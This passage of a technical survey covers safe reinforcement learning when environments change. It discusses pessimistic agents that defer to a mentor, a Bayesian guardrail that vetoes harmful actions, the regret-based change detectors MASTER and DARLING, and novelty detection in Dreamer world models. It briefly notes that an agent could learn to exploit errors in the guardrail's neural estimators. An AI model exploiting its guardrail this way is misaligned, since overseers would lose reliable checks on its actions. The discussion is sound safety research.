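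Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy in the true environment is eventually at least the mentor's, to within any margin. The probability of deferring also tends to 0 with probability 1. This happens because the agent keeps deferring, and sees the results, as long as the mentor might do better. Its retained models then become accurate about the mentor's policy, and the planner can adopt that policy if it is better. Neither result bounds how long this takes.

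The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is any condition on the history, up to and including the latest action, that a program can check within set limits on time and memory. The agent's set must contain every world model that a program can run within corresponding limits. Then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

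1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is a copy of the true environment in which reward is zero forever once E happens, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof relies on the copy and the true environment making identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall very far, because the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably always retains the copy, in which any plan that immediately causes E is worth zero. It chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth zero in the worst case, defers to the mentor.

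The designers do not have to define the disaster they want to prevent, but they have to choose β. If the copy has a prior weight of one in a million and they accept a 1% risk, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to disaster later" is itself an event, so it could serve as E, but Cohen (2020), in a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, points out that checking for it may take more computation than is available.

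### When the dynamics change

A model of whole histories can include a change in dynamics, such as "crossings succeed 95% of the time until step 10,000 and 5% of the time afterwards". If the agent had this model from the start, it needs no separate alarm, because data that contradict its other models automatically shift weight to this one.

Suppose a model with a constant rate of 95% is a million times as probable as the model with the change when the change comes. Each fall is 19 times as likely under the changed dynamics, so five falls in a row make the model with the change more probable. A pessimistic agent takes the change into account sooner. If these are the only two models, an agent with β = 0.99 retains the model with the change after four falls, and an agent with β = 0.9999 does so after two.

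None of this works if the set contains only models with constant rates. The posterior then stays close to the ordinary learner's pooled estimate, and after a long record even the worst retained model's rate is barely lower. If the only change in the set is to a rate of 50%, the agent will adopt that model and become confident in another wrong rate. The theorems cover neither case, because the true environment is not in the set.

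Cohen and Hutter solve this with a very large set, which can contain every probabilistic environment that a program can simulate, and so every change that a program can describe. But the prior weights must sum to 1, so models with very late changes must start with very little weight. If the odds against a change at step t are t² to 1, it takes five falls in a row for a change at step 1,000 to become the more probable explanation, and ten for a change at step 1,000,000. The detection delay therefore grows only logarithmically with the agent's age.

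The safety theorem offers less protection after a change, because it concerns first occurrences and the robot has already crossed the ice thousands of times. "Crossing after step 10,000" does count as a new event, but guarding against it requires a β high enough to retain a model in which the ice becomes deadly at exactly that step. Earlier data don't support that model over one in which the change comes at a different step, so an agent this pessimistic would also retain models with many other steps and refuse to cross then too.

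### A bound on harm across plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes. The guardrail ranks world models, which the paper calls theories, by their posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

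In the canal example, the breaking-ice model has 4% of the total weight. A guardrail with α at 0.04 or below would keep that model and reject the crossing, even though the average probability of sinking is only 4%.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm among the retained theories is never below the true probability of harm. This bound holds even if the dynamics change, because each theory covers an entire sequence of observations. They also proved a bound for independent data from a fixed distribution, but it holds only after enough data and would no longer hold if the distribution changed.

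Like Cohen and Hutter's theorems, both bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, objects that the bound guarantees nothing if this condition fails. To check the condition, someone would have to establish that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original problem. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by deriving bounds from partial theories, which would explain only what matters for a decision, so no single theory would have to describe the whole environment correctly. They list this as an open problem.

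### Hypotheses that leave room for change

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens the requirement. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. For example, a hypothesis might say that the success rate of each crossing lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The rate may vary within this range from one crossing to the next, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. A hypothesis is true as long as the actual distributions stay within its sets, so it need not describe how or when they change. The paper gives the example of a household robot whose own movements follow fairly regular probabilities while the people around it do not.

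Kosoy's wider theory of such agents is infra-Bayesianism. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, it addresses cases where an agent cannot include the true environment among the possibilities it starts with.

Appel and Kosoy measure an agent by its regret against a true hypothesis:

regret = T × (best worst-case reward per round) − (total expected reward over T rounds)

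For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they proved that an algorithm can keep regret after T episodes to about H·√(S³·A·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Suppose the rate drifts between 0.7 and 0.9. With the earlier rewards (10 for crossing, −20 for a fall and 0 for the bridge), the hypothesis with that range guarantees an average reward of at least 1 per crossing. If this hypothesis is in the class, an agent with low regret will eventually average about 1 or more, without modeling how the rate drifts.

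An abrupt thaw is harder to handle. If the rate falls from 0.95 to 0.05, a hypothesis stays true only if its range includes both rates. Crossing is then worth −18.5 in the worst case, so the best guaranteed reward is 0, from the bridge. Low regret now means only doing about as well as an agent that always took the bridge, even though crossing earned much more before the thaw. If someone had included a model with the thaw at the right time in Cohen and Hutter's set, that model would support a much better plan.

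Appel and Kosoy's guarantee also doesn't rule out disasters. Each episode of their robust MDPs starts from the same initial state, so an agent can have low regret overall even if some early episodes end badly. Cohen and Hutter's theorem is about avoiding the first disaster.

### The cost of computing the worst case

In the post, Cohen concedes that the agent is "definitely not tractable". The approximate algorithm in the paper goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards, up to the point where discounting makes later steps negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, each sequence is 22 steps long. Even with just two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ sequences.

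The algorithm also picks the worst model anew at every step, whereas the definition picks one for the whole plan, so the algorithm is more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems. Suppose one model gives a crossing a 90% chance of success on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, and another gives the reverse. Each model predicts an average of one success from the two crossings, but the algorithm can use the 10% chance on both days and predict 0.2 successes.

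Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan goes badly. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and warn that an agent could learn to exploit the networks' errors. In a post about *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of their co-authors acknowledges that obtaining an accurate posterior is the hard part.

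### Dependence on the prior, and paralysis

The safety bound depends on w(μ_E), the prior weight of a model that nobody has written down. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the agent for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of the true model. The weight of the copy that predicts disaster would rise in proportion. If the copy starts out a million times less probable than the true model, no amount of learning changes that ratio until E happens. β therefore has to remain extremely close to 1 for complicated events.

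At such values of β, harmless new actions become a problem too, because every action the agent has never tried has its own disaster model, which no data can refute until someone tries the action. After a change in the dynamics, familiar actions may have become dangerous, and the safe response may be one the agent has never tried. The agent would then depend on a mentor who may not understand the new dynamics either.

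Cohen and Hutter respond to the worry about endless deferral by arguing that Y equals zero only finitely often, because actual rewards always stay above a fixed positive amount. They give no limit on how many times this can happen. Cohen also says in the post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows how severe the problem can be. An agent chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on ten hidden binary values, so it starts with 1,024 equally probable theories. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that uses the average probability of harm. A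 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list controlling overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor.

Some reliance on a mentor may be unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any algorithm, in general, either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, both the rate of asking and the gap between the algorithm's performance and the mentor's can approach zero as the run gets longer.

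*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent and quantifies its deferrals. The agent maximises ordinary expected value, but its models allow rewards as low as −L, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With L = 100, a 4% chance that crossing leads to a reward of −100 forever lowers the value of crossing from 0.76 to about −3.2, so the robot takes the bridge. If even the best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times to explore, but they do so less and less often.

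The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w of one in a million, this bound is about 1.4 million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent's shortfall relative to the best of several mentors shrinks at a known rate, whereas the 2020 results cover only one mentor and don't include a rate.

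Protecting against more complicated events still requires a much larger L, which doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The agent is also uncomputable, and it cannot be the first to cause any event simple enough for the guarantee to cover, even if the event is harmless or useful.

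## Guarantees for detecting change, and the horizons they need

Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent eventually does as well as its mentor, but their theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Researchers in non-stationary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn while their environment changes, try to prove such limits by bounding the total reward an agent loses because of changes it wasn't told about. Two of their algorithms, MASTER and DARLING, don't need to know in advance when changes will come or how many there will be. Neither has a cautious fallback policy. When they signal a change, they discard what they have learned and start exploring again.

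### Regret against a changing optimum

An environment is piecewise stationary if its dynamics and rewards stay fixed between change points. The usual theory divides the agent's experience into T episodes and judges the agent by its dynamic regret:

dynamic regret = Σ over episodes t of (V*_t − V_t)

Here V*_t is the value of the best policy under the dynamics of episode t, and V_t is the value of the policy the agent used.

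Suppose the robot crosses the canal once per episode, and its success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.05 after 500 episodes. With the earlier rewards, a crossing is worth 8.5 before the change and −18.5 after it, and the bridge is always worth 0. A robot that keeps crossing for 20 episodes after the change and then switches to the bridge has a dynamic regret of 20 × 18.5 = 370. A robot that takes the bridge from the start has a regret of 500 × 8.5 = 4,250. Dynamic regret therefore penalises needless caution as well as late detection. By Appel and Kosoy's measure, the second robot would have no regret if its hypothesis allowed both success rates.

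If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the environment has L stationary periods in T rounds, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is about √(LT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten periods in a million rounds, this is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the largest possible regret. The guarantee is useless when the environment changes quickly. If it changes every 50 rounds, for example, L and √(LT) both grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round never shrinks. Steady drift has the same effect.

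### How MASTER looks for changes

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduced MASTER, which adapts a learner designed for a fixed environment to a changing one. At every step, the learner must produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. In a fixed environment, the average gap between this estimate and the actual rewards must shrink at a known rate ρ(t), typically a multiple of 1/√t.

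A single learner can easily detect that its rewards have fallen below its estimate. It is much worse at detecting that an action it rarely tries has improved. For example, a robot that learned to use the bridge during a thaw may not find out that the canal has frozen again. MASTER therefore keeps starting new copies of the learner, which have no earlier estimates and so try the ice again.

MASTER works in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and randomly schedules the copies at the start of each block. In a block of 1,024 steps, with ρ(t) = 1/√t, one copy always covers the whole block. Each of the 16 stretches of 64 steps gets its own copy with probability 1/4, and each of the 256 stretches of 4 steps gets one with probability 1/16. This gives, on average, four copies of length 64 and sixteen of length 4, along with copies of the lengths in between. At each step, the shortest copy that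 covers the step acts and learns, while the others pause. Short copies can reveal large changes early but cannot reveal small ones.

Two tests compare the rewards with the estimates:

Test 1: average reward during one copy's run ≥ U + 9·ρ̂(length of the run)

Test 2: average of (estimate − reward) since the block began ≥ 3·ρ̂(steps since the block began)

U is the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. The margin ρ̂(t) equals 6·(log₂T + 1)·ln(T/δ)·ρ(t), where δ is the permitted probability of error. Test 1 detects improvements, such as the canal freezing again, because a new copy earns more than the old estimate. Test 2 detects deterioration, such as a thaw. If either condition holds, MASTER restarts from scratch with a block of length one.

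Wei and Luo's main theorem limits dynamic regret over T rounds with L stationary periods to about √(LT), or to a similar bound based on the total amount of change if that is lower. Earlier methods, which restarted on a fixed schedule or used a sliding window, guaranteed at best L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), even when given the number of changes. With ten periods in a million rounds, the earlier bound is about 21,500 and √(LT) is about 3,200.

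### Alarms that cannot go off

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are very large. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) examined the tests' thresholds in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so no observed difference can exceed 1, but over a million steps the margin in Test 1 is at least 15.6, even with the most favourable choice of δ and the longest possible run.

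The margin shrinks as T grows, and they proved that the observed difference can reach it only when T is at least 1.24 billion, even for the largest possible change. If the observed difference can be at most 0.1, T must be at least 313 billion. For Wei and Luo's learner for a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, the minimum is 143 billion.

The 1.24 billion figure comes from Test 1, which has the larger constant. By the same calculation, Test 2 could trigger from about 80 million steps, but only if the agent expected the maximum reward at every step of the block and always received nothing. In any realistic case, neither test would trigger in a run of that length.

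The regret bound has the same weakness. At a million steps, the full expression is about 1.4 billion, but even an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most a million. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the bound stays above the largest possible regret until the horizon T exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

They also simulated a five-armed bandit over 100,000 steps, with 4,000 runs for each setting. MASTER never raised an alarm. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts at random on one step in twenty. The table compares it with a detector by Besson and colleagues that monitors each arm's rewards directly and makes the agent try every arm from time to time. The figures are the average number of alarms, some of which may be false.

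| Changes in 100,000 steps | MASTER | Direct detector, large changes | Direct detector, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 84 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98 | 148 |

The direct detector worked well when large changes were rare. When changes came about every 32 steps, it raised an alarm for at most 5% of them, because there was too little data between changes to distinguish one period from the next.

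An engineer could lower MASTER's thresholds to make its tests sensitive enough to be useful, but Wei and Luo's proof would no longer apply. Their theorem describes how regret grows in the limit, and practical runs are far too short to reach that limit.

### An error in the regret proof

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) later extended the calculation to tabular MDPs, whose states and actions an algorithm can list. The minimum rises to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, because a learner's regret is larger when it has to learn about many states. At a billion episodes per second, that would take more than 450 years. For the simplest problem in the paper's experiments, the minimum is 7.7 × 10²⁰ episodes.

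They also report an error in the proof of the regret bound. The proof must show that soon after a change, a copy of suitable length will start and reveal it. Wei and Luo need the probability that a copy starts at a given step, given that the block is still running, but they use the probability from the original random schedule. A block ends as soon as a test goes off, which depends on which copies have already run, so knowing that the block is still running changes the probability.

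Gerogiannis and colleagues show that dropping the condition does not repair the calculation, and they doubt that an easy fix exists. The bound may still be true, but it would need a different proof. Even if proved, it would exceed the best possible regret for tabular MDPs by a factor of H, the number of steps in an episode. The result about the thresholds does not depend on the error and can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic.

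### DARLING's scheduled probes

DARLING, short for Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning, also adds change detection to an ordinary learner. But it monitors the environment's rewards and transitions directly instead of checking whether the learner performs as well as promised. It works as follows:

1. In ordinary episodes, the learner acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which the agent picks every action at random. The learner never receives these data.
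3. For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, DARLING keeps a record of the rewards from probing episodes. For each possible next state, it also keeps a record of ones and zeros that shows whether the transition led there.
4. After each new entry, DARLING tests whether the average of that record has changed.
5. If any record fails the test, DARLING resets the learner and erases all the records at the end of the episode.

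The experiments use a generalised likelihood ratio test. For each split of a record into an earlier and a later part, the test compares how well two separate averages fit the data with how well a single average does. It raises an alarm when the log of the likelihood ratio exceeds ln(n^1.5/δ), where n is the length of the record. Unlike CUSUM, it can be used without knowing the dynamics before or after the change.

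Suppose the robot's record shows 19 successes and one fall in 20 crossings, with the fall near the beginning, and the robot then falls on every later crossing. The experiments use δ = 1/√50,000 for a run of 50,000 episodes. After five new falls, the logarithm is 9.8, still below the threshold of 10.2. After the sixth, the logarithm is 11.2 and the threshold is 10.3, so the alarm goes off.

However, the test counts only falls in probing episodes. If one episode in 100 is a probe, and the robot crosses in half of the probes, it needs about 1,200 episodes to collect six falls. Meanwhile, the learner may send it onto the ice hundreds of times, and the test ignores any falls that result. Separating the data this way keeps the theory simple, because the learner's preferences cannot bias the test, but it discards the most urgent evidence when the robot can be damaged.

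### The lowest possible regret

Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved what they believe are the first lower bounds on dynamic regret for piecewise-stationary MDPs with episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes, every algorithm has a regret of at least about

√(S · A · H³ · N · T)

in some environment. Their proof uses an environment in which the agent walks down a branching tree and picks an action at the end, which leads to a good or a bad state with nearly equal probability. One combination of place, action and time is slightly better than the rest. In some versions, another combination, which the agent tries least often, is better still. An agent that explores too little misses it, and an agent that explores a lot pays for its poor choices.

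The best combination can change at each change point, so the agent has to search again. It incurs regret of about √(SAH³n) in a stationary period of n episodes, and summing over the periods gives the formula. Quadrupling the number of changes therefore doubles the unavoidable regret.

DARLING matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but only under two conditions. Random actions must reach every state, at every step of an episode, with some minimum probability p. The change points must also be far enough apart for the test to collect enough data before and after each one.

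### What the two conditions demand

The 30-state chain in Suilen and colleagues' experiment illustrates the first condition. Random actions move the agent forward half the time and otherwise return it to the start, so it reaches the far end about once in 540 million attempts. If the dynamics changed only there, random probing would almost never reveal the change, even though a trained agent visits the far end constantly.

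The second condition becomes demanding even in small environments. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions and episodes of 20 steps has 8,000 combinations of state, action and step. DARLING has to keep 8,000 records of rewards and 800,000 records of transitions. To collect n entries for each combination, it needs roughly

A · n / (p · α) episodes

where α is the fraction of episodes that are probes. Until the first restart, the theorem sets α to √(SAH) / (2·√T·(ln T)²), which makes one episode in 586 a probe if T is 50,000.

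The whole run then contains 86 probes with 1,720 transitions, or about one transition for every five combinations. The likelihood ratio test needs at least 14 entries in a record to raise an alarm, even if an outcome goes from never happening to always happening. It might detect a change at the starting position, because every probe begins there, but it would miss most other changes.

Lengthening the run adds probes only slowly, because α falls as T increases. Suppose that random actions take the agent to each of the 100 cells equally often, so p is 0.01, and that 20 entries per combination are enough. DARLING then needs 8,000 probes, and by the formula, T must be about 9 billion for a run to contain that many. This is far below MASTER's 10¹⁹, but still too long a run for a robot.

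In MDPs with very many states, DARLING can instead assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. Changes in the underlying parameters then show up in any d state-action pairs whose features are linearly independent, so DARLING monitors only d pairs for each step of the episode. To find suitable pairs, the theoretical version acts at random for 32·A·d·ln(128·A·H·d·T/p) episodes after every restart. With ten features, a p of 0.05 and the other numbers as before, this is about 32,000 of the 50,000 episodes. In the experiments, DARLING skips this phase and picks pairs with linearly independent features.

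### DARLING's results

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear problems over 50,000 episodes. The changes came at random times, averaging up to 659 per run. DARLING earned more total reward than MASTER and the other methods in every setting. It also performed well under drift, which its theory does not cover. The tabular version took 0.83 milliseconds per episode.

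The researchers acknowledge that almost all of these experiments violate the conditions of their theorems. With 659 changes, the dynamics change every 76 episodes, but on the grid described above, the theorem's schedule would probe only once every 586 episodes. On a problem of that size, DARLING could not detect changes one by one, and its high reward would mostly reflect the quality of its base learner. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for DARLING as a learning method than for its detector.

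### Probing against caution

To detect a change from experience, an agent has to visit the states and actions that the change affects, a requirement that Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) call unavoidable. The robot that always takes the bridge never visits the ice, so it can't detect a change there. DARLING has the opposite problem, because it sends the robot onto the ice at fixed intervals, however dangerous the ice was last reported to be.

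Random actions are especially risky near a hazard. On a grid with four directions, an agent next to a cliff steps over the edge on one random move in four. Such falls increase dynamic regret very little, because a ruined episode adds at most H and the next one starts afresh. If a tenth of the 86 probes on the grid ended in a crash, the agent would crash about nine times. That number is negligible in the regret bound, but a single crash might destroy a quadrotor.

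An agent that cares mainly about safety could give up the guarantee of detecting changes in actions it avoids. If it misses such a change, it loses reward when the action has become safer and nothing when the action has become more dangerous. Only changes in the actions it takes can hurt it, and its ordinary experience provides evidence of these without probing.

Its fallback policy is an exception. A robot that crosses the ice every day has no recent data about the bridge, which may have closed since the robot last used it. When the ice gives way and the robot needs the bridge, its model of the bridge may be as outdated as its model of the ice. If the robot regularly probed by following the fallback policy instead of taking random actions, it would discover such a change at little risk, but it would still miss changes elsewhere.

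Forced exploration does not always reduce regret. In the 2024 bandit simulations, Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested two detectors that relied only on the learner's own exploration. When the changes were large, both had lower regret than the detector with forced exploration. But those learners explored optimistically, and a cautious agent would have given the detectors much less evidence.

### Updating a plan after a change

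Even after an agent detects a change and knows the new dynamics exactly, it has to revise its plan, and a small change can alter the values of many states. If a bridge closes, every route that used it loses value, including routes that start far away.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked how much computation an algorithm needs to keep an approximate value for the starting state up to date as the dynamics change. Each change moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. The algorithm could always recompute everything, which takes about S·A·H backups if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

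They proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. The average time per change cannot grow as slowly as (SAH)^0.99, or any other power of SAH below 1. This limit matters little for the grid, because a computer can recompute the values for its 8,000 combinations almost instantly. With 10¹² combinations and a billion backups per second, each small change would take about 17 minutes of computation.

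The proof turns a problem about comparing sets into an MDP. The problem has two large collections of sets, B₁ to B_n and C₁ to C_n, with elements drawn from a small common pool. The task is to tell whether some C lies inside some B or every C has only a tiny overlap with every B. If SETH is true, no algorithm can do this in much less than n² steps.

In the MDP, each action corresponds to one of the sets B. The agent lands on a random element of the chosen set and earns a reward if that element also belongs to the current C. The value of the starting state therefore gives the largest overlap between the current C and any of the sets B. Moving to the next C only requires changing which elements lead to a reward, which takes few changes because the pool is small. An algorithm that could update the value quickly after each change would therefore solve the whole set problem too quickly.

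For example, let the sets B be {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. If C is {1, 2}, it lies inside the first set, and the agent succeeds with probability 2/4. If C is {2, 5}, each set B contains only one of its elements, and the best probability is 1/4. To widen this gap, Papadimitriou and Peng give the agent another attempt whenever it misses. With two attempts, the probabilities become 3/4 and 7/16. In the full construction, the starting value is at least H/4 if some C lies inside a B, and at most H/100 if all overlaps are tiny, so even a rough estimate of the value is enough to distinguish the two cases.

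Changes that only add actions, such as a newly opened bridge, are easier to handle. An algorithm can keep the value accurate to within ε in about H⁵/ε³ steps per addition, however many states there are. New actions can only raise values, so the algorithm can ignore small increases until they add up to a significant one. This saves steps only in very large MDPs, since the formula already gives 3.2 million steps with H = 20 and ε = 1. It also doesn't help with the changes that call for caution, such as a thaw that makes an existing action worse.

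Papadimitriou and Peng stress that their bound concerns the worst case. Many real changes affect only a few nearby states, and an algorithm can update only those. The proof also does not cover neural networks and other approximations that generalize across states, though Papadimitriou and Peng suspect that a similar result holds there. They suggest that an agent should explore further after each change and start from scratch when exploring no longer helps much.

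### The status of SETH

In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that contradicts SETH, the condition in their theorem. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of constraints, each involving at most k of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

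OpenAI reports that one of its models found an algorithm that counts the solutions in subexponential time for any fixed k, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. In subexponential time, the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. News reports present the result as a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a weaker assumption than SETH that concerns only 3-SAT. SETH implies this hypothesis, so a disproof of it also counts against SETH. A computer checked a version with a slightly weaker time bound, which is still low enough for the disproof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

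Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem remains correct, but it rules out a fast method for updating plans only if SETH is true, so after this disproof it no longer rules one out. Such a method may still not exist. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, remarks in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the research built around it would not simply disappear. In Papadimitriou and Peng's proof, the step from the set problem to the MDP does not use SETH, so a fast way to update plans would still give a fast way to compare the sets. The new k-SAT algorithms do not automatically provide a fast way to compare the sets, because the proof reduces k-SAT to the set problem, not the reverse.

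Anyone arguing that updating is hard now has to assume directly that the set problem is hard, and there is less reason to believe that than before. The disproof also doesn't make planners faster, since Anthropic's paper states that its result has no bearing on solving such formulas in practice.

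## Image-based world models that flag a changed environment

DARLING keeps a separate record for every combination of state, action and step. An agent with a camera can't do this, because it almost never receives the same image twice. It needs a world model that compresses images and generalises between them, so that it can compare each new image with the model's prediction. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check to Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to act mostly inside their own world models. The check is meant to detect novelties, defined as sudden, permanent changes in the environment's appearance or dynamics.

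### The latent state in Dreamer

Dreamer replaces each image with a latent state, a compact code that the model learns during training. At every step, the model does the following:

1. It updates a summary of the past, h, from the previous summary, the previous latent state and the last action.
2. It predicts the current latent state, z, from h alone. This probability distribution is the prior.
3. When the image x arrives, it corrects the prediction using both h and x. The corrected distribution is the posterior.
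4. It reconstructs the image and predicts the reward from h and z.

In DreamerV2, the version that Zollicoffer and colleagues used, z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Training improves the reconstructions and brings the prior and posterior closer together. The model can then simulate a future by skipping the third step and feeding each predicted latent state back in. The agent learns its policy from simulated sequences of 15 steps.

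The usual measure of how far one distribution Q is from another distribution P is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / Q(z) )

The KL divergence KL[P ‖ Q] is zero when the distributions P and Q are equal and large when Q gives a low probability to values that are likely under P. KL[posterior ‖ prior], known as Bayesian surprise, therefore measures how much the new image changed the model's estimate of the situation. Dreamer has a single distribution over latent states rather than a set of plausible dynamics, so high surprise can trigger an alarm but doesn't give the agent a worst case to plan for.

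### A limit that the model computes for itself

A detector could raise an alarm whenever surprise exceeds a fixed number, but choosing that number requires some idea of how large the changes will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compare surprise with a limit that the model recomputes at every step. They obtain four distributions over the latent state by giving the model the history, the image, both or neither, with an empty history in place of a missing one. The detector raises an alarm unless

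KL[both ‖ history] ≤ KL[both ‖ neither] − KL[both ‖ image]

The left side is Bayesian surprise. On the right, the terms that involve only the "both" distribution cancel, which leaves

average of ln( p(z given image) / p(z given neither) )

with each z weighted by its probability given both inputs. The right side therefore measures how much the image by itself helps to identify the current latent state.

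If the model assigns probability 1 to one latent state when given both inputs, each divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the other distribution assigns to that state. The table shows three cases for the robot at the canal.

| Case | Neither | Image only | History only | Left side | Right side | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.08 | No |
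| Unexpected fall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.08 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.69 | Yes |

In the second case, the history made the fall seem unlikely, so the surprise exceeds the limit. In the third, the image alone is evidence against the correct state, so the limit is negative and the alarm goes off however low the surprise is.

With the figures in the first two rows, the alarm goes off when the actual state's probability given the history is below 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the model had learned that one crossing in five ends in a fall, a fall would not trigger the alarm. The limit therefore tolerates some aleatoric uncertainty. But the detector tests each step separately, like Shewhart's rule, so small errors never add up to an alarm.

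In a familiar environment, the inequality holds only if training has made the history a good predictor, which keeps the left side near zero, and the image is informative, which keeps the right side positive. Early in training, neither condition is met, so the detector flags everything. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the left side is exactly zero and that the model matches the true distributions. Even then, the right side is not positive for every image. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the bound a useful approximation and note that it can fail even when the environment has not changed.

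### False alarms and delays

The researchers trained agents in a small grid world with a key and a door, four Atari games and four simulated robots seen through a camera. They then changed each environment without changing the policy. For comparison, they tested two other detectors. One measures the pixel difference between the images decoded from the prior and the posterior. The other, by Danesh and Fern, compares observations with the predictions of an ensemble and accumulates the errors with CUSUM. Both detectors need thresholds, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

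The table lists average delays in steps for some of the changes. The last column gives the AUROC of the surprise score, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Environment | Change | Bound | Pixel difference | Ensemble | AUROC of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars turn black | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| Freeway | Cars freeze | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Grid world | Movements reverse | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
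| Walker | Friction rises | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 0.99 |
| SeaQuest | Gravity drifts upwards | 46 | 24 | 157 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | One arm stops working | 53 | 23 | 348 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped | Joint damping rises | 113 | 53 | 103 | 0.51 |

The bound immediately detected a change of colour and changes in dynamics that obviously affected the next image. It was slow to detect the useless arm in boxing, although that change surely affects the match, and surprise was no better than chance at recognising the stiffer joints. Accumulating the score over time might have shortened the delay in SeaQuest, where surprise separated the steps well but took 46 steps to cross the limit. It would hardly help with the quadruped, where the scores barely differed.

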